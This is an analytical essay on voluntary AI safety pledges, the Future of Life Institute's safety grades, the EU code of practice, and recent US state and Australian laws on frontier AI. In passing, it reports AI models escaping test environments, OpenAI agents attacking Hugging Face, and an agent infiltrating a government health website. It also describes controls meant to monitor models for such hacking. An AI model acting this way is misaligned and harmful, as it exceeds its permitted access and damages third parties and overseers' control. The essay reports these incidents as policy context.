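Leading AI developers have repeatedly agreed to sign safety promises beside presidents, ministers and a king, whereas some financial firms and online platforms went to court to escape a label. Signing requires little of a company at first and brings publicity and some official goodwill, while a developer that declines may have to explain why. Campaigners and academics have since tried to find out whether signatories kept their promises, and some publish safety grades for companies that did not ask to be graded.

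| Pledge | Known signatories | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | No deadlines and no auditor |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Eventually 20 companies, including the six above, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) | A published safety policy by February 2025 |
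| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | An auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Paris text, 9 November 2026 | Seven companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI | A public directory of test results, with no date |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others | Nothing specific |

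Anthropic and OpenAI signed all five, and Microsoft signed all but the Accord. A few Chinese developers signed in Seoul, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 President Biden announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined the following summer. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and mark AI-generated content. Elon Musk's xAI, which had only just launched, did not sign.

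The White House appointed nobody to check whether AI companies kept the safety pledges they made in 2023. In October of that year, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Scores for protecting model weights were especially low, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

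A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since developers have good reason to keep their defences secret and could earn points only for what outsiders could see. But a company can hire an auditor to confirm that its defences exist without describing them. Two years after the first companies signed, the public could not tell whether most signatories had kept their promise to protect model weights, which matters a great deal if a model is dangerous in the wrong hands.

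The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, contains later evidence on two of the other promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use outside testers, but the developers pay some of them, and almost no company lets independent experts review its safety evaluations. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

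The members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that they had done so successfully, but it did not say which companies had shared what, so outsiders cannot judge how much they shared.

### A deadline set in Seoul

At a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy would explain at what point a model's risks became intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. Four more companies signed later.

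By December 2025, METR listed 12 companies with such policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All 12 had signed the commitments, so 60% of the signatories had published a policy about ten months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute found that two other signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, still had no policy by mid-2026.

The pledge cannot explain all 12, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first policies before the Seoul summit, but it probably explains some of the others. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from Paris as the deadline arrived, lists new policies from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. No law yet required such a policy. The cluster of dates suggests the deadline affected when these companies published and perhaps whether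 they did.

This is stronger evidence that a pledge can change what companies do than the EPA's 33/50 programme produced, although the companies only had to write a document. The documents vary in how much they would restrain the companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, few of the policies contain numerical thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell in advance which test result should trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. xAI's policy does not name anyone with authority to act when a model crosses a threshold, which led one reviewer to call the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

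### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Signatories to the Seoul text also made the much more demanding promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

Anthropic had similarly promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced the binding promises with industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. All four companies signed the Seoul commitments, so counting published policies makes compliance look better than it is.

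A reasonable argument for Anthropic dropping its promise to pause is that a careful developer that stops alone loses customers and staff, and leaves the frontier to companies that take fewer precautions. The counterargument is that Anthropic knew this when it made the promise in 2023. The promise was valuable because it was meant to hold even when keeping it hurt the company, and Anthropic gave it up as its models were becoming more dangerous.

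It is hard to show that the retreat damaged Anthropic's reputation. The institute's reviewers criticized it severely, and one wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic kept its overall grade of C+ from the previous edition and received a B- for its safety framework, the highest grade of the nine companies. The other leaders had weakened their pledges too, so Anthropic's standing relative to them suffered little.

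Some of Anthropic's other grades fell. Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, an article on a Croatian technology site, reported that the company received an A- for both governance and information sharing in an earlier edition. In the summer of 2026 it received a B for governance and a B+ for information sharing. The reviewers' evidence on information sharing mentioned the new policy, which may have contributed to the lower grade in that category, but the institute does not give reasons for each change.

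Public opinion would be even harder to interpret. The month Anthropic weakened its policy, it also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Any change in its reputation that spring could reflect either decision.

A pledge to pause only if others do has a logical weakness as well. If four developers each promise to stop if the other three stop, they all keep their word whether they all stop or all carry on. They need somebody to tell them when to stop. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had each said they could support a coordinated pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that their proposals do not define what would start or end a pause or who would decide, and that no company has offered to go first. A standards body such as SAFA could coordinate a pause, if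 competition law allowed it.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

News reports used two names for the same document, the Accord and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that the second is the Accord's subtitle. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length from a signed document with that title, which contains the same promises from the same six companies as the Accord.

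The companies promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes any faults
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them

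The mention of hacking was clearly a response to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that all three had reported incidents in which their models got out of test environments.

The Accord is stricter on paper than the 2023 commitments because it uses outside auditors. But the auditors will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a company with modest goals could pass, as under Responsible Care. The auditors' reports go to the board, and no published account mentions a duty to make them public. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write shared standards, which could eventually give auditors firmer criteria.

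On 3 December the White House met the companies and set dates. By 31 December, according to CNA, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards in place, and its board committee "will aim to" have met. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, though the wording about the committee does not sound binding. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

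Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no formal means of enforcement but could still have some legal effect. The FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it might investigate a company that claimed to follow the Accord while ignoring it. The Accord could also affect lawsuits over accidents because, as Wildeford points out, courts judge negligence partly by what similar companies do. If six developers all hire outside auditors, a seventh that never signed the Accord will find it harder to argue that doing without one was reasonable.

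Signatories also have a political reason to meet the deadlines. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that a new federal task force, announced on 4 October, will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That period ends around 1 February, a day after the last deadline. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn their promises into law, so a missed deadline would give Congress an argument for doing so.

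Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the Accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Baker Botts reports doubts about how strict and clear the controls are, and notes that they do not seem to apply to the wider industry.

### Paris and Dumfries House

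President Macron announced another text on 9 November, after a remote meeting of governments and companies. Libnanews (2026), a Lebanese news site, reports that seven companies signed it and names Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The signatories pledged to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. They also agreed that evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results should go into a public directory.

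The directory is the most useful part of the plan because it would let outsiders see which companies had contributed nothing. Macron's office gave no timetable or penalties. Mistral signed, but it had also signed in Seoul and still had no published safety policy in mid-2026, so a signature may be weak evidence that a company will follow through.

The Dumfries House Principles are broader and vaguer. They are named after the Scottish house where King Charles gathered technology executives and others in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that holds conferences on international affairs, drafted the ten principles. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Amazon sent an executive to the launch reception at Buckingham Palace, but that does not mean it signed.

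The signatories accept that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans should stay in control of it. The principle that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National, could have consequences if applied. That responsibility could mean paying compensation or only expressing regret. It is unclear whether the principles are binding, and they set no dates or tests that would let an outsider identify a company that had broken them.

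Several developers had made overlapping promises to three audiences within ten weeks. This could cause the confusion over labels that Harbaugh and colleagues describe. A customer who hears that a developer has "signed the safety pledge" may not know whether an outside auditor has checked the developer's work or whether its representatives only attended a reception at the palace.

### How the AI Safety Index works

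The Future of Life Institute publishes safety grades for AI companies whether or not they cooperate, as OSHA did with its press releases about fines. Unlike OSHA, the institute has no inspectors and relies mostly on what companies choose to reveal.

For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. They used company documents, research papers, test results and news reports, and sent each company a questionnaire. They sorted the material into 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety means a company's plans for systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

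Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert covered only the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains with equal weight. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in summer 2026 |
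|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade for existential safety, a D+. Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies failed. The highest grade in any category was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing.

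Between the last two editions, four companies' grades fell, three stayed the same and only Meta's rose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting alternative. The weakened pledges to pause support this interpretation better than the grades do, because the grading changed between editions. The institute added indicators on military use and major safety incidents in 2026, and the panel gained a member, so a company's grade could have fallen even if its behavior had not worsened.

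Small movements are also easy to overread. A C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and the report's own text calls its grade a C+ in one place. Suppose, as an illustration, that four experts graded each domain. If one of them had raised OpenAI by a single step in one domain, its overall score would have risen by

0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6 = 0.0125

Two such changes would have been enough to keep its C+. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large for such changes to explain. DeepSeek's grade went from F to D and back within a year, and the panel could have contributed to this as well as DeepSeek.

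### Companies' responses to the grades

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire in 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and xAI failed to answer for the first time since the Index began. The five companies that answered also received the five highest grades. Companies with better safety practices may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade directly, because it provides evidence and is one of the 37 indicators.

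However, companies that answer candidly can expose themselves to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to internal use of its models, and the report criticised it for testing too late. OpenAI also said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, and the institute published that answer. A company that left these questions blank would have looked secretive, but it would not have supplied evidence against itself. Anyone who grades companies partly on voluntary answers therefore has to penalise silence more than an embarrassing admission.

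Mistral came last in its first appearance. It told AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open-weight models, so it cannot control how people modify or use them. Some indicators, such as those on protecting safeguards from modification, favour companies that keep their models on their own servers.

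Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the questionnaire without success. His reply does not fully address the complaint about open models, but other parts of the report do. Mistral could publish a safety policy or protect whistleblowers regardless of how it releases its models. Z.ai, which also releases open models, answered the questionnaire and ranked four places higher than Mistral.

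A related objection is that the Index favors American companies, since Chinese companies follow government rules and make fewer public promises of their own. The institute gives its experts a summary of Chinese law to help them allow for this difference. It still advises Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish their own safety policies, because it does not think waiting for government instructions is adequate for very powerful systems.

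The institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company with good paperwork and poor practice could therefore get a good grade, which is another case of symbolic compliance. The institute also cannot assess practices that companies rarely discuss in public, such as their spending on protecting model weights. Most of the 2023 signatories scored zero on protecting weights, so neither the institute's grades nor the scoring of the 2023 pledges could establish how well companies protect them.

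Its independence is also open to question. In October 2025 the institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and one indicator is whether a company's leaders have signed it. Only Z.ai's chief executive had signed. The institute also chose the panel, which includes several people who publicly campaign for stricter rules. Still, the experts, not the institute's staff, assign the grades, and the published report includes the evidence they used. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether one harsh or generous expert changed a result.

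### Cases in which criticism changed a practice

Outside pressure has changed some practices at AI companies, but the best-documented cases involve angry employees or simple requests for information rather than low safety grades.

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google responded by promising not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that Google later took on a large contract with Israel, dismissed employees who protested against it, and formally dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and world politics. The employees had won a concession, but keeping it depended on their continued influence.

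OpenAI changed course faster after Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Altman, its chief executive, said publicly that he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former employees from these agreements. The cause is unusually clear because the company acted within days and Altman referred to the criticism. As with the unionised workplaces in Johnson's study of OSHA, the story's readers included employees whose goodwill the company needed.

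The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, is the clearest case of a grade having an effect. In October 2023 the researchers scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclosed, and the average score was 37. For the May 2024 edition, they asked developers to submit reports on themselves, and the average rose to 58. The companies revealed previously unpublished information on about 17 questions each. In the next edition the average fell to around 40, although the researchers had also changed the questions and the group of companies. Grading can evidently lead developers to disclose more, but it hasn't kept them doing so, and the index measured only disclosure.

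Other improvements followed criticism, but the criticism may not have caused them. Bug reported that OpenAI was the only company with a published whistleblowing policy at the time of the earlier edition, and by mid-2026 Anthropic had one as well. The institute had been grading companies on this, but whistleblowers' groups had also been asking for such policies, and Anthropic may have had its own reasons.

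Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is similarly ambiguous. It published a fuller safety policy and tested its models more thoroughly, and the panel noticed a change of attitude after Meta reorganised its leadership. New managers might have made these changes without a poor grade. Meta also rose partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Legal requirements may also explain the fuller safety policies. The Future of Life Institute writes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated theirs as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The four companies without a policy were the three Chinese developers and Mistral, even though Mistral is subject to the European rules.

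## Voluntary codes backed by law: the EU code of practice and recent statutes

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, including Mistral. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that don't sign must still comply and prove it another way.

### How the EU code works

Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The first two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few companies whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models.

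The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is similarly capable. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, though it can argue that its model is an exception. Hassabis's proposal does not include a duty to notify.

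Developers of these models must test them, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign and follow the code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) says signatories would probably also face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act supports the prediction about fines because it requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when setting them.

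The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. They had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, take the model off the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The cost of the Act's own duties is the same whether or not a developer signs, so it drops out of the joining condition. Let *S* be what signing saves in paperwork and expected fines, and *X* the cost of anything in the code that goes beyond the Act. A developer that looks only to its own interest signs when

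*R* + *S* > *X*

Suppose that signing saves $6 million and the additional measures cost $20 million. Recognition then has to be worth only $14 million for the developer to sign. In the earlier example, it had to be worth more than $80 million before the careless developer would submit to a review that it had to pass. The amount is lower here because the law already requires the developer to pay for most of the work.

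### Who signed and who refused

The code had 26 signatories at first, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. The Commission gives no reason for the drop and warns that some signatures may take time to appear. The four large companies are still on the list, as are Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The list also includes little-known companies such as Dweve and Open Hippo. The safety chapter probably does not apply to them, so they can appear beside Google with little extra burden.

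Meta refused to sign the code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His first complaint is hard to accept, because a company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and has no agreed method of proving that it does. His second complaint is more plausible, since the Act's duties are broad and the code turns them into detailed measures. In the terms used above, Kaplan was claiming that *X* is large.

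xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. It now has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta could have made the same choice, so it apparently objected to more than the copyright chapter.

No Chinese developer appears on the list. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai would still have to comply with the Act if they offered a covered model in the EU.

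Meta and xAI signed the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord, which have no formal enforcement. They became more selective when a regulator could use a commitment to judge their conduct. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but their choices suggest that they dislike binding commitments more than public ones.

So far, signing the code is also weak evidence of how a company behaves. xAI got its F in the AI Safety Index despite having signed the safety chapter, and Mistral signed the whole code without publishing a safety policy. Mistral may still be following the code, which requires signatories to send their safety framework to the Commission's AI Office but to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public does not know whether Mistral is complying, though the AI Office may.

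### What refusal has cost

There is no public evidence that Meta lost customers or was otherwise harmed by refusing to sign the code. Its grade in the AI Safety Index rose slightly after the refusal, although its better testing and fuller safety policy could have hidden a small penalty for not signing.

The most likely downside for Meta of not signing would be stricter scrutiny, but the Commission has had its powers for only a few months and has not publicly linked any action against Meta to its refusal. Refusing may even have helped Meta in Washington. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so signing could have hurt Meta's standing with the administration even if it earned goodwill in Brussels.

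Meta did give up one club benefit, a place on the signatories' task force, which the AI Office chairs and which discusses guidance, technical developments and research. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had joined and that it first met at the end of January. Members can tell officials how the code works in practice before those officials judge anyone by it. But this advantage may not last. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the code covers the period until Europe adopts formal technical standards, which any company will be able to follow without signing anything.

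### California's outside verifiers

California recognises the organisations that check AI companies, rather than the companies. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires the state to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors.

The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers. The agency must consider verifiers' technical skill, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. A verifier can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire a verifier. The agency must also announce that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system.

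The register is due a year later, and from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors will be allowed to sell audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the rules stop auditors from assessing their own work or negotiating for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier draft would have kept them from working for that client for 12 months afterwards. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an offending auditor from the register.

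Neither law makes the findings public. A registered auditor gives its report to the company that ordered it, including any faults and any evidence that the company withheld. A developer can therefore advertise a good report and keep a bad one private. Buyers could treat a developer that won't show its report as having failed, much as the Future of Life Institute penalises companies for not answering its questionnaire. But buyers would need to know that such reports exist, and most consumers will not.

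Independence will also be hard to define. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. An outside investigator may need a developer's models to study what they did, but one that cannot afford to work without the developer's help has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

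### How SB 813 lost its legal reward

An early draft of SB 813, from March 2025, offered developers far more than recognition. If a state-approved private body had certified an AI model, a person injured by the model could not have won a lawsuit accusing the developer of carelessness, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally. The same protection would have covered companies that used the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity".

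In April, the committee persuaded the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, to weaken it. Under the amended version, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but the injured person could have rebutted that presumption with evidence.

That presumption later disappeared as well. By early 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission to designate the verifiers (California Legislature, *SB 813*). The draft that reached the Assembly in the summer had the commission write two sets of standards, a minimum set for compliance with the law and an advanced set for systems that went well beyond it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes supporters who thought the advanced standard would give careful developers "a credible way to show it". The advanced standard was the closest the bill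 came to a prestige label for developers. Amendments on 24 August removed the standards and the commission.

The law that Newsom signed has one clause about lawsuits, which makes a developer's audit under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case claiming that its AI system caused harm. This adds little to what developers could already argue. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the March 2025 draft, pointed out that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards.

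The clause could still make some developers feel obliged to hire an auditor. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, warned that companies might buy audits defensively. It asked for a guarantee that the lack of an audit would not by itself prove negligence. The enacted text protects a company from liability based solely on failure to follow a standard, but does not mention the lack of an audit.

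The association also objected that "a state designation can itself convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public", even though California disclaims any endorsement. If the association is right, verifiers will gain prestige from the state, and developers can gain some of it by hiring them. It is therefore important that California refuse to designate weak verifiers, because Harbaugh and colleagues' model suggests that buyers who cannot tell strict verifiers from lax ones will assume that a developer chose the easiest.

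### The case for and against legal protection

Immunity could attract a developer that recognition does not. In the earlier example, the careless developer gains $50 million from joining (recognition plus club benefits) but would have to spend $90 million to meet the standard. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it also faces a 5% chance of an accident costing $1 billion in damages, and that meeting the standard would reduce that chance to 2%.

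| | Without immunity ($ million) | With immunity ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition and club benefits | 50 | 50 |
| Expected damages avoided by joining | 30 | 50 |
| Cost of meeting the standard | 90 | 90 |
| Net gain from joining | −10 | +10 |

When the reward for joining is immunity from lawsuits, the developer joins and the public is safer. This reward can attract companies that ignore prestige, because a developer can want legal protection without caring about its reputation.

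Immunity weakens a developer's incentive to take further precautions once it is certified. Suppose a precaution would cost $5 million and reduce the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. A developer that pays for its accidents would take the precaution because it would save $10 million in expected damages, but one with immunity would save nothing and would not take it. The Senate committee made this argument when it warned of a "check-the-box" approach in which developers do only what certification requires. People injured in the remaining accidents would also have to bear their own losses.

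A rebuttable presumption reduces this problem but is also less attractive to developers. With these figures, the careless developer joins only if the presumption defeats more than half of the claims that would otherwise succeed. A presumption that strong makes the further precaution no longer worth its cost.

Immunity also depends heavily on honest verifiers. If a lax verifier accepted paperwork that cost $1 million, the careless developer would keep its 5% chance of an accident but avoid liability for one. The committee feared that verifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a verifier.

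Supporters replied that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulation, and that independent experts could revise their standards as it developed. That is a good reason to let experts write standards, but a weaker reason to cancel an injured person's claim. The committee suggested that the trust that certified developers would earn from customers and government buyers might be enough of a "carrot". California's final law comes close to testing this idea, because trust is almost the only reward it still offers.

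Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, describes how recognition could gain legal force without immunity from lawsuits. He proposes giving perhaps three organisations a year tax credits, government contracts and a presidential medal, and requiring them to publish some of their safety practices. If other developers copied those practices, courts could come to treat them as the standard of "reasonable care" when judging negligence. Even a developer with no interest in the medal would then risk losing a lawsuit if it ignored those practices. The benefit would come from holding careless companies liable, whereas immunity protects certified companies from liability.

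Arbel's evidence that medals work is less convincing. He cites the low injury rates at workplaces in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, but those workplaces needed low rates to qualify. He also cites a study that estimated benefits of about $820 for every dollar spent on the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, an American prize for well-run organisations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award, commissioned the study.

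He argues that a company cannot reliably fake the achievement needed to top a public safety ranking. But he also writes that scores on safety benchmarks often correlate with a model's general ability, so a ranking based on them could honour the most capable developer instead of the safest. Judges could avoid this by assessing particular safety methods, as they would for his proposed medal for breakthroughs.

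### Laws that bind developers without their consent

In April 2026, Arbel saw little political appetite for compulsory rules in the United States, but California already had one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also explain how they take account of national standards and industry best practice. If SAFA published respected standards, a large developer would probably have to address them in its framework even without joining.

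An earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly outside audit, with the results going to California's attorney general, but legislators dropped the requirement. In May 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which largely copies SB 53 but restores the audit. Auditors must say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any important departures from the law and disclose their own conflicts of interest. State officials can obtain the report, and the developer must publish a summary even if the findings are bad, whereas California's AB 1405 lets a developer keep a bad report private.

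OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and the governor indicated he would sign it. Their support makes sense because a developer that already pays for outside checks is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals must pay too. A congressional discussion draft published in June would go further by requiring federally licensed verifiers to carry out checks twice a year.

Australia announced its plan on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure of it inadequate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting. A new regulator would enforce them. The government has not yet published a bill.

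| Law | Who is covered | Checks | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of models above 10²⁵ training operations, or that the Commission designates | The Commission can demand documents and test models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations with revenue over $500 million | Published framework and incident reports; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
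| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of large models with revenue over $500 million | Yearly outside audit with a public summary | The Assembly committee's account mentions none |
| Australian plan | "Frontier AI" companies operating in Australia; threshold undecided | Independent evaluation and incident reports | "Significant penalties", amount undecided |

Fines under the AI Act can be much larger than those under SB 53. If officials had a 25% chance of catching a breach, as in the earlier example, a developer would face an expected penalty of at most $250,000 per violation under SB 53. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion would face up to $75 million under the AI Act. A developer can also make SB 53 easier to comply with by promising less, because it writes its own framework. The Illinois audit has the same weakness, since an auditor can confirm that a company follows its framework even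 if the framework is modest. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission does not have to accept a developer's own view of how much safety is enough.

Australia may add a narrower legal protection. Its parliamentary committee on AI recommended limiting how the government could use information that developers volunteer about incidents. The announcement did not mention these limits, but the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore something similar. Such a rule would reward companies for admitting failures, whereas OSHA's injury limits gave workplaces a reason to hide injuries. It need not stop injured people from suing, so it avoids the main objection to the early draft of SB 813.

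### Enforcement has barely begun

It is too early to tell whether compulsion under these laws makes AI developers safer. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the Commission gained its powers only that August, and California's verifiers and auditors will not be in place for at least another year. Companies updated their safety policies as deadlines approached, but companies can do that without changing their conduct, as Responsible Care showed.

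Researchers will struggle to isolate the effect of signing the EU code, even with several years of records. All the large developers that operate in Europe are subject to the Act, so signatories can be compared only with Meta and perhaps a few others, which differ from the signatories in many other ways. The $500 million revenue threshold in California and Illinois won't offer the kind of natural experiment that OSHA's cut-off for press releases did, because so few developers are near it.

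In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 partly as a way to collect the missing evidence. The law lets developers choose their own methods and gives officials some power to check their claims. As of November, California had not yet decided how detailed the frameworks should be or how officials should sort through incident reports. Those decisions will affect what anyone can learn from the law, because officials cannot check a framework that contains no measurable promises.
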